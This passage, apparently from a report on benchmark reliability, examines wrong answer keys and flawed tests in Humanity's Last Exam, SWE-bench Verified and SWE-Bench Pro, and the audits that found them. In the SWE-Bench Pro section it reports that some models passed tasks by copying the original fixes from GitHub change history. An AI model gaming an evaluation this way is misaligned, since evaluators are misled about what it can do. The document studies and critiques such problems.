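Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent therefore comes from different rules for counting disagreement. Under the single-reviewer rule, the makers' estimate is just below the lower end of FutureHouse's interval, and the two sets of questions were not identical.

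The makers have a good reason to prefer several reviewers, because in some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, or a basic concept, that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. But discussion can also make the rate look too low. The question's writer takes part, knows the question best and may have prize money at stake, so a hesitant student may defer to the writer.

The makers compare their 15.4 percent with disagreement rates in other well-known machine learning benchmarks. The figure is about five times OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, though looking up a date is much easier than checking a research question. Even by the makers' figure, a model that answered every question correctly might be marked wrong on about one in seven.

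They also argue that some outside reviewers misunderstood the questions. HLE deliberately includes knowledge that contributors gained from their own experiments, which may not appear in any publication. This explains why a reviewer might find no support for a correct answer. It is less convincing when published evidence contradicts the answer, as FutureHouse reported, though an experimenter can be right when the literature is wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper's description of every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", because nobody else can easily verify an answer that depends on one laboratory's unpublished observations.

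The makers say some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, whereas outside reviewers looked for sources that would support the answer on its own. A question about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, tests this defence well. It asks what adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on", and the keyed answer is nectar. Three of the other basic options are plants or aphids found only in New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live, which leaves nectar and fungus. Nectar is a sensible choice between the two, but the question asks what observers have recorded, and FutureHouse could not find a record of snakeflies eating nectar. The keyed answer may still be correct, because the question writer's rationale refers to several papers with such records.

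This defence doesn't help with the ampule or oganesson questions, which have no options to choose from. Where it does apply, the key marks only the most plausible option. Choosing that option shows that a model can compare the alternatives, but not necessarily that it can determine whether the statement is true.

HLE's makers accept that errors remain. They plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which faulty questions make further progress hard to see.

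### A revised version, with 689 questions left uncertain

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, re-examined all 2,500 public questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and AI models attempted each question several times. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.

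Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections for the faulty questions that seemed repairable, and models suggested others. In-house experts then chose or combined these corrections, which had to preserve what each question was meant to test. In the end, 1,143 questions were revised and 689 remained uncertain. The other 27 percent of HLE passed unchanged.

Not every revised question had a wrong answer. Some needed changes only to the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. Others had faulty notation, which accounted for 95 percent of the wording faults in computer science questions. When the fault was in the answer, the answer was usually plainly wrong. In one mathematics question, the formula given as the answer failed when reviewers worked out small cases. In a medical question about a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, the answer key placed the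 damage in the wrong part of the brain.

Models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark. The score of GPT-5.2, one of the leading models of early 2026, rose from 33.4 to 43.3 percent on the text-only questions. On those with a changed question or answer, its score rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent.

These scores also give a rough estimate of how many questions changed in a way that could affect grading. If GPT-5.2 did equally well on the unchanged questions both times, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26 percent, of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 24 to 29 percent for the other six models. These shares are well above the makers' disagreement rate of 15.4 percent, even before counting the uncertain questions, though some of the changes only repaired notation.

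After the revision, every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the benchmark as a whole. This is expected given the original filter, since a question that was not hard could pass it if the answer key was wrong and the models' correct answers were marked wrong. Models also helped produce the new answers, which could also explain the higher scores.

Zhai and colleagues treat the models' output as supporting evidence and leave the final decision to experts. Still, models could influence the result at several points. If strong models repeatedly failed a question, experts might examine it again. In the repair stage, a model received the question, the old answer and earlier models' responses, and had to produce a correct answer. Models also chose among candidate repairs and audited the finished question. Experts who see a confident solution from a model may accept its mistakes,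 as crowd workers did when they saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

The process was probably also better at finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. If a model's answer matched a wrong key, nobody had a reason to recheck the question. Zhai and colleagues guard against this in principle by not accepting agreement among models as proof, but the experts who screened the questions would have had to notice the error unaided. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from revising the key towards the answers models tend to give. This could be tested fairly cheaply by having experts who have seen neither the old answers nor any model's output answer a sample of the revised questions.

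One revision shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. It asks what share of proposals the target should accept when the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two models' calculations in slightly different ways and so produce different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had run the check on real hardware could defend the original answer as the kind of practical knowledge that HLE's makers wanted to include. Both answers are reasonable because the question doesn't specify whether it is about the algorithm or the hardware.

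The 689 uncertain questions may still be correct. Zhai and colleagues used this category when experts could not resolve a disagreement, when the answer required unusual assumptions or an authoritative source, or when the subject was beyond the reviewers' knowledge. An unresolved disagreement may mean that the question has no settled answer, but a gap in the reviewers' knowledge is not evidence of a flaw, since a suitable specialist might quickly confirm the answer key. The released data therefore label the source of the uncertainty and the kind of expertise needed to resolve it.

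Much of the uncertainty reflects which experts were available. Repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, reviewers marked most question texts in engineering, the humanities and social sciences as uncertain and hardly any as definitely faulty. In mathematics and biology, they judged more than 92 percent of the question texts valid but more than a third of the answers wrong. Mathematics may look more error-prone simply because its errors are easier to prove.

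When expert judgement is the standard of correctness and the available experts can't judge a question, only the writer's judgement supports the answer key. A model that gives a different answer is marked wrong, whether the mistake is the model's or the writer's. This applies to 28 percent of the questions in HLE. Leaving them out would make the score more reliable, but the benchmark would then mainly cover subjects in which Alibaba's reviewers could check the answers.

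## Tasks graded by software tests: SWE-bench and its verified versions

A programming benchmark can grade submitted code automatically by running it through a set of tests, whereas reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had to judge for themselves whether an answer was right. But tests can reject working code or accept faulty code, so people who verify such a benchmark have to judge the task description and the tests, as well as confirm that a solution exists. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the most widely used programming benchmarks, passed human checks, but later audits found many faulty tasks in each.

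### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Users report bugs and request features by opening an "issue". Someone who has a fix submits it as a "pull request", often with tests that confirm it works. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the fix, and kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

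The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests, which are of two kinds. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix, so they should show whether the model has solved the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the fix, and show whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes all the tests of both kinds.

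The original fix proves that the problem has a solution, but not that someone who has only the issue and the old code can pass the tests. Programmers write these tests to confirm one fix, and may have settled its details in a discussion that the model never sees. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is going out of use, in the exact words that the developers later agreed on, including two version numbers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls this task nearly impossible.

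*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) counts a task as underspecified if its description omits necessary information that appears only in the original fix or its tests. The scikit-learn task clearly qualifies. One could equally say that the description is an ordinary bug report and the test is at fault, because it should accept any reasonable repair.

### What 93 developers checked in 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and suspected that faulty tasks made the models look weaker than they were. It worked with the SWE-bench team to recruit 93 developers with Python experience, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first passed a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They had time to get to know the code of the 12 projects the tasks came from, but were not necessarily experts in it.

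Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and on how likely its fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A 0 or 1 meant no problem or a minor one, and a 2 or 3 meant a serious one. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings on each question, so a single developer could remove a task.

At least one developer found a serious fault in 38.3 percent of the descriptions and in 61.1 percent of the tests. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the tasks because of these faults or other major problems. About 540 remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the hardest as it could and picking the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible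 tasks and not just hard ones.

The developers estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task, assuming the engineer could find the solution, but did not solve the tasks themselves. Their estimates may be far off. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe a small trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Engineers in the trial needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks that the developers had estimated at under 15 minutes each.

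"Verified" therefore meant that three developers had read a task and none had seen a serious problem. Nobody had shown that a person given only the issue and the code could write a fix that passed the tests.

### The audit of February 2026

Over six months in 2025 and 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

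- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the original fix and so rejected other working fixes.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

A task from sympy, a mathematics library, is an example of the second fault. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, and its tests cover all three. The description mentions only one, so a model that fixes only that issue will fail the tests.

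The first fault can be harder to see. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to specify what kind of value a variable holds. If a type hint marked a variable as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show that.

The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. Suppose another programmer solves the problem just as well but calls the function `read_type_hint`, or adds the same lines to an existing function. The diagrams now show the types, as the user asked, but the test file stops with an import error because `get_annotation` doesn't exist. None of the tests in that file run, so the benchmark records a failure without checking the diagrams.

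Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen this fault. They meant to exclude every task whose tests call a newly created function, because the name is arbitrary and even a human developer might be unable to guess it. Their program looked for such tasks by running the tests without the fix and checking for import errors. The pylint task somehow passed this filter and then a review by three developers.

The audit gives a lower bound for the whole benchmark:

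> 82 / 500 = 16.4 percent

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI chose them because o3 had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so faulty tasks were bound to be more common among them than among the other 362. The share for the whole set is 16.4 percent only if the engineers were right about all 82 tasks they judged faulty and the other 362 contain no faults. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, 2.7 points above the 80.9 percent that models had reached.

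Earlier estimates were lower. In June 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. From this they estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent for the whole set. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their review, still gives that estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

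A later estimate, in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), is higher. Two AI models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks, without the original fix, and both flagged 117 tasks (23 percent) as having tests that would reject some reasonable correct fix. On a separate set of tasks whose status was already known, the two models had jointly flagged 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and 4 percent of those without. Correcting for these error rates hardly changes the 23 percent, but the known tasks were all clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

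Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 failed fixes from 30 leading systems. Of these, 61 percent passed, though some probably did so only because the new tests were too lenient. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed fixes passed, and most of the passing fixes that Aggarwal and Hu inspected solved only part of the problem. The gap between 61 and 29 percent is still good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject working code.

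METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports contrary evidence. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, including 31 fixes for 27 tasks that had failed the tests. Among those 31, the maintainers found a valid fix for only one of the 27 tasks (3.7 percent).

With so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 percent. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers, because they could reject working code for poor style. They accepted only 68 percent of the original human fixes, all of which had passed the tests and been merged into the project. Even so, METR's result is a reason not to assume that most fixes that fail the tests are correct.

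### Why three reviewers missed what six found

The 2024 developers may have been fairly good at finding faults and still missed many, because so many of the original tasks were faulty. If 16.4 percent of the 540 tasks that passed were faulty, the developers missed about 88 faulty tasks. If only half of the 1,160 tasks OpenAI removed were really faulty, the developers caught 580 of 668 faulty tasks, or 87 percent. Three independent reviewers who each notice half of all faults would catch about the same share, and six would catch 98 percent, though fewer if they tended to miss the same faults.

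Some faults may have stayed in because a developer noticed them but rated them 1. The line between a minor and a serious fault is partly subjective, and the 2026 engineers may have drawn it differently. They were also examining tasks that a strong model kept failing, which gave them more reason to suspect the tests.

The biggest difference, however, may be that OpenAI now had many competent attempts to compare with the tests. Without them, a reviewer can spot an unfair test only by thinking of a correct fix that it would reject. For the pylint task, the reviewer has to notice one function name in an import line, realise that it appears in neither the issue nor the old code, and imagine a solution without it. When a model has already written such a solution, the reviewer only has to work out why it failed. In 2024 there were few good attempts to learn from, since GPT-4o solved only a third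 of the tasks even after the faulty ones were removed.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of such attempts in auditing another programming benchmark. In a first audit, an AI model and a human auditor compared each task's description with its tests and original fix, and flagged 161 tasks. A second audit examined failed attempts by four combinations of model and software, and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed.

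In 2024, OpenAI could have applied blind re-answering to software by paying developers to solve each task from the issue and the code alone, which would have produced alternative fixes. By the developers' time estimates, the 500 tasks would have taken at most about 500 hours, although METR's trial suggests they would have taken longer.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

OpenAI chose its 138 tasks from those that o3 had trouble with, so its audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests. They used AI models to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by producing plausible but wrong fixes and then writing tests that would reject them.

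The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of 11,041 fixes from 30 leading systems, all of which had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place.

One of their examples concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses a text password, so 25 fixes that leave out the conversion pass it. They fail a new test that uses a number as the password. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numerical passwords. One could argue that the new test is too strict, and that some of the 2,184 rejected fixes were good enough.

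METR's maintainers also found faults in code that had passed the tests. They reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without being told who had written them. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected the original human fixes, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but in others the code did not solve the problem or broke something else. The models got no chance to respond to such comments, although a human developer normally would.

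Strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, so the two faults may partly cancel out in an average. They don't cancel out for any particular system, because a system that writes unusual but correct code loses marks on the strict tests, while one that writes careless code gains marks on the weak ones.

### Solutions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its issues and fixes are all public and come from projects whose code many model developers use for training.

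OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added the parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2, so the model had evidently learned about the change in training.

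To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the corrected line of code and its line number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the number of affected tasks is unclear.

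Contamination makes unfair tests more misleading. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass the pylint task, while an equally capable model that wasn't trained on the fix will probably fail. A model could also pass such a task by guessing the detail or inferring it from the surrounding code, but luck is an unlikely explanation for 31 passes on tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

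Even if the developers had removed every faulty task in 2024, a model could still pass the remaining tasks from memory. The descriptions and tests for those tasks can stay sound for years, but after the next training run a pass may no longer be evidence of any programming skill. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

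*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder benchmark built by Scale AI. The original fixes for its tasks average 107 lines of code across four files. To reduce contamination, Scale AI took the public tasks from projects whose licences may discourage companies from training commercial models on their code.

The makers also tried to prevent the faults of the earlier benchmark. People rewrote each description and added a list of requirements. The description states any function or class names the tests expect, which would have fixed the pylint task. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Deng and colleagues describe all the tasks as "human-verified".

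In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, tests and models' attempts. In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. In a second review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the public set.

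The engineers formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis, which should have reduced anchoring. They may still have expected to find faults in tasks a filter had flagged. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both figures leave out any faults the filter missed.

Some tests were too strict and others too weak, and some descriptions left out requirements or were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

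OpenAI concluded that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it.

### How a model can pass a broken task

Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the other tasks could score at most 70 percent, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones. That score corresponds to 587 tasks passed. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were not broken, so at least 105 of the 587 were broken. By the agent-assisted count, at least 56 were.

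Weak tests explain some of these passes. Dan and colleagues describe a task that asks for a cache, which stores data a program needs often. The tests check only how the code handles errors, so a "save" function that does nothing and a "load" function that never finds anything would both pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if a model passed all 69, at least 36 of its other passes would have to come from tasks with other faults.

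A model can still pass a test that is too strict if it happens to make the same choice as the original developer. The 30 leading systems solved an average of 31 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict, compared with 88 percent of the other tasks. Some strict tests reject few correct fixes, such as a test that requires a particular wording for an error message when most programmers would choose that wording anyway.

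Models could also copy the answer. According to Dan and colleagues, one leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still passed only 237 of those when they blocked access to the site. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models copied solutions from the project's change history.

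### Other audits and Scale AI's reply

Researchers outside OpenAI have found problems at a similar rate. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35 percent of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks as having overly strict tests, though Aggarwal and Hu could not measure false alarms on this benchmark because they had no set of its tasks known to be sound. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written tests, used an AI-based audit to find tasks with good official tests. The audit scored each task's tests from 0 to 100, and only 461 of the 731 tasks reached the required 80.

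Scale AI replied in October 2026 with a revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. They counted each task once, under its main fault:

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
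| The description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or the computer set-up decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total is 480 tasks, or 66 percent of the original set, but it isn't comparable to OpenAI's estimate of the share of broken tasks because more than half of the changes concern the machinery that runs the tests. Some scripts, for example, ran a project's entire test suite when only a few tests counted, so correct code could fail because the run exceeded its memory or time limit. The first four rows cover faults closer to those OpenAI looked for. They add up to 212 tasks, or 29 percent, which is very near OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks.

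When a task's description left out a behaviour that the tests checked, engineers added it without explaining how to program it. They did not change tests to match a description, and they usually removed a task if its tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then wrote code from the revised description. The revision was accepted only if that code passed the hidden tests.

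SWE-bench Verified lacked this blind check. One success shows that a competent person can write a passing solution from the description, but not that every correct solution would pass. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, solves all but four of the revised tasks, or 99.4 percent. Newer models and the repairs each account for some of the rise from 80.3 percent. One task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models reported it as "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". No system had solved the original version. After engineers added that the program should drop the ".app", all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it.

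Dan and colleagues also cut models off from the internet during the test, but a model could still remember a fix from its training, since the original fixes are all older than the models. A score of 99.4 percent on sound tasks is therefore strong evidence that the descriptions and tests now match, but weaker evidence of how well the same system would do on code it has never seen.

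## Errors that human checks missed, and their effect on scores

Human reviewers approved many of the faulty items that later audits found in Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect of such items depends on how common they are and on how often each model gives the answer that a wrong key marks as correct. Wrong keys can therefore change models' rankings as well as their scores.

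### How wrong keys can reverse a ranking

A model's score has two parts, one from items with correct keys and one from items with wrong keys:

> score = a(1 − e) + em

Here *e* is the share of items whose answer key is wrong, *a* is the model's accuracy on the other items, and *m* is how often the model's answer matches the key when the key is wrong. Suppose *e* is 15 percent, which is about the share of answers in Humanity's Last Exam that experts dispute, according to its makers.

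| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items (*a*) | 92% | 90% |
| Rate of matching wrong keys (*m*) | 2% | 20% |
| Points from sound items | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Points from wrong keys | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Score | 78.5% | 79.5% |

Model A is better at the task, but Model B ranks first. This happens whenever the weaker model's lead in *m* is more than (1 − e)/e times its deficit in *a*. With 15 percent of keys wrong, a deficit of 2 points requires a lead of just over 11 points. With 3 percent wrong, OpenAI's estimate of the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA, the required lead is about 65 points, so a reversal is much less likely. Models only half a point apart in *a* could still change places if the weaker one led by about 16 points in *m*.

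Some models match wrong keys far more often than others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* compared reward models, which score responses roughly as human raters would, on items whose keys were probably wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched those keys 78 percent of the time, against 38 percent for its peers. On a benchmark with 5 percent wrong keys, that gap would raise its score by two points relative to theirs. The model may have seen benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but its responses alone can't show which.

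Wrong keys also account for a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose a model gets 98 percent of sound items right on a benchmark with 5 percent wrong keys, and its answers match none of those wrong keys. It fails 6.9 percent of the items, and 5 of those 6.9 percentage points come from the wrong keys. Strong models' scores on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, are all close to the maximum, so a few questions can change a model's rank considerably. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before a revision of GSM8K and second from the top afterwards.

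### Is expert agreement a ceiling?

If a fraction e of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys, a model that answers every sound question correctly and never matches a wrong key scores 1 − e. GPQA suggests treating the rate of expert agreement, 74 percent on its full set of questions, as this ceiling and ignoring differences between models that score above it. It argues that lower scores are still meaningful despite the errors, as long as models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to match wrong keys.

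A model can still score above this ceiling, as the GPQA paper acknowledges. If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, a model that gets every other question right and matches a fraction m of the wrong keys scores 1 − e + em. If 26 percent of the keys in a four-option test were wrong and the model guessed at random on those questions, it would score 80.5 percent. It would score higher if it had learned which mistakes question writers tend to make.

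Expert agreement is also only a rough estimate of the share of correct keys, but the bigger problem is that scores below the ceiling can't be relied on either. Models A and B both score well below their ceiling of 85 percent, yet their order is wrong. The condition that GPQA attaches to its argument would rule this out, but it may not hold. For example, a weak model that has memorised the answer keys will match the wrong ones long before it can answer every sound question.

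By the formula, however, wrong keys can add at most *e* to the gap between two models, which would happen if one model matched all of them and the other matched none. If 15 percent of the keys are wrong, they could easily produce a one-point lead on their own, but not a lead of more than 15 points.

### Finding suspect questions from models' answers

To use this rule, researchers need to know roughly how many keys are wrong, but rechecking every question is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. In 2025 Gema and colleagues analysed its errors and introduced MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated version. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, they found enough wrong keys to change the ranking of models.

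In the same year, Vendrow and colleagues revised several benchmarks on which leading models already had near-perfect scores. They looked for questions on which models' answers varied, then checked these for ambiguity and wrong answer keys. Using the annotations from GSM8K-Platinum, their revision of GSM8K, Truong and colleagues count 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (8.8 percent) as invalid, although they also give the rate as about 5 percent.

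Truong and colleagues look for a more specific pattern than disagreement. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, and enter 1 for each response marked right and 0 for each marked wrong. If a question's answer key is correct, models that do well overall should usually do better on it than models that do badly, but a wrong key can reverse this.

Suppose five models have overall scores of 95, 90, 80, 65 and 50 percent. The top three correctly answer 90 to the ferry question, and the other two answer 150 because they don't account for the clocks. The correlation between the models' marks on this question and their overall scores is 0.91 with the correct key but −0.91 if the key is 150.

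This statistic is the item-total correlation. A second statistic averages a question's correlations with every other question, and a third compares those relationships with what chance would produce. For all three, Truong and colleagues assume that a model's average score captures everything about its ability that matters for the benchmark. They also assume that, among models of equal ability, success on one question does not help predict success on another. If both assumptions hold, no two questions should be negatively correlated, so a question with negative values is worth rechecking.

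Truong and colleagues applied the second statistic to nine benchmarks, including medical exams, Thai exams and parts of MMLU, and had the 50 most suspicious questions in each reviewed by hand. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

One Thai question asked how many nouns a passage contained, but the correct answer, seven, was not among the options. The software that converted the scanned exam to text had probably confused the Thai numerals for three and seven, which look alike. Anyone who counted correctly would see the error at once, but a check that skipped this question would miss it.

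The 84 percent covers only the 50 questions that looked worst, so it is not an error rate for any benchmark. Valid questions can also look suspicious if a benchmark tests several skills. In an exam mostly about finance, a question on Thai grammar might be easiest for models that do badly overall. The method works better with more models from more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

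*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a more elaborate model of the same pattern. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. The audit fits this curve to each question:

> chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × S(k(θ − b))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Very weak models match the key at rate *c*, and very strong ones at rate *d*. For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. The audit fits the curve once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, then compares the two fits. A better fit with *d* at 0 means that stronger models tend to match the key less often.

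The audit covered 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 19,164 questions fitted, the falling curve explained 874 better. Among the 200 with the strongest evidence, excluding those where the choice was a matter of taste, 95 percent had wrong answer keys. For one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked correct included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

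However, the 95 percent figure comes from GPT-5.4, not people. GPT-5.4 read other strong models' arguments for each answer and judged whether the key was right. It was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of suspicious questions. A more important limitation is that both the selection of suspicious questions and the verdicts on their keys depend on strong models' judgments. If strong models share a misconception, it can cause a correct key to be flagged and then judged wrong.

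Neither statistical method can analyse a question on which every model gets the same mark, because the marks don't vary. The item response audit set aside 27 questions on which every general-purpose model had disagreed with the key, and a person inspected them separately. This limitation is serious for benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept questions because models failed them. Wrong keys in such a benchmark may be statistically undetectable until some models' answers begin to match them.

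### Faults outside the answer key

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the answer key is right. Truong and colleagues examined how HELM, a widely used leaderboard, had graded the first 100 GSM8K questions, and judged about 30 of the questions invalid. One had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and the other 28 had grading faults.

One question asks how much Peter paid for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The answer is $7, but models that followed the question's notation and wrote "$7.00" got no credit. Checking the question and the key before release would not have revealed this fault, because it appears only when the grader scores actual responses.

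In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, SecEval, limited responses to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3 percent because some error messages happened to contain the correct answer's letter. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4 percent.

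On another benchmark, the grading program left unreadable responses out of the total. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and so scored 100 percent. Its score would have been 0.2 percent if the program had counted all 1,000 questions.

Faults like these may affect only one or two models, whereas a wrong answer key is the same for every model. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, limits and grading rules, nine of the ten models they tested moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

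### Models as auditors

Berriche and colleagues also looked for errors in the answer key by flagging 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with it. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these questions. It confirmed 238 errors (23.8 percent) and judged 653 flags to be false alarms. The other 107 fell into neither group.

Berriche and colleagues checked only disputed questions, so they don't apply the 23.8 percent figure to whole benchmarks. The 238 wrong answer keys are about 0.5 percent of the 48,662 questions in the audit. If the checker was right about those keys, the true share is at least that high, because the audit would not have flagged a question where most models matched the wrong key.

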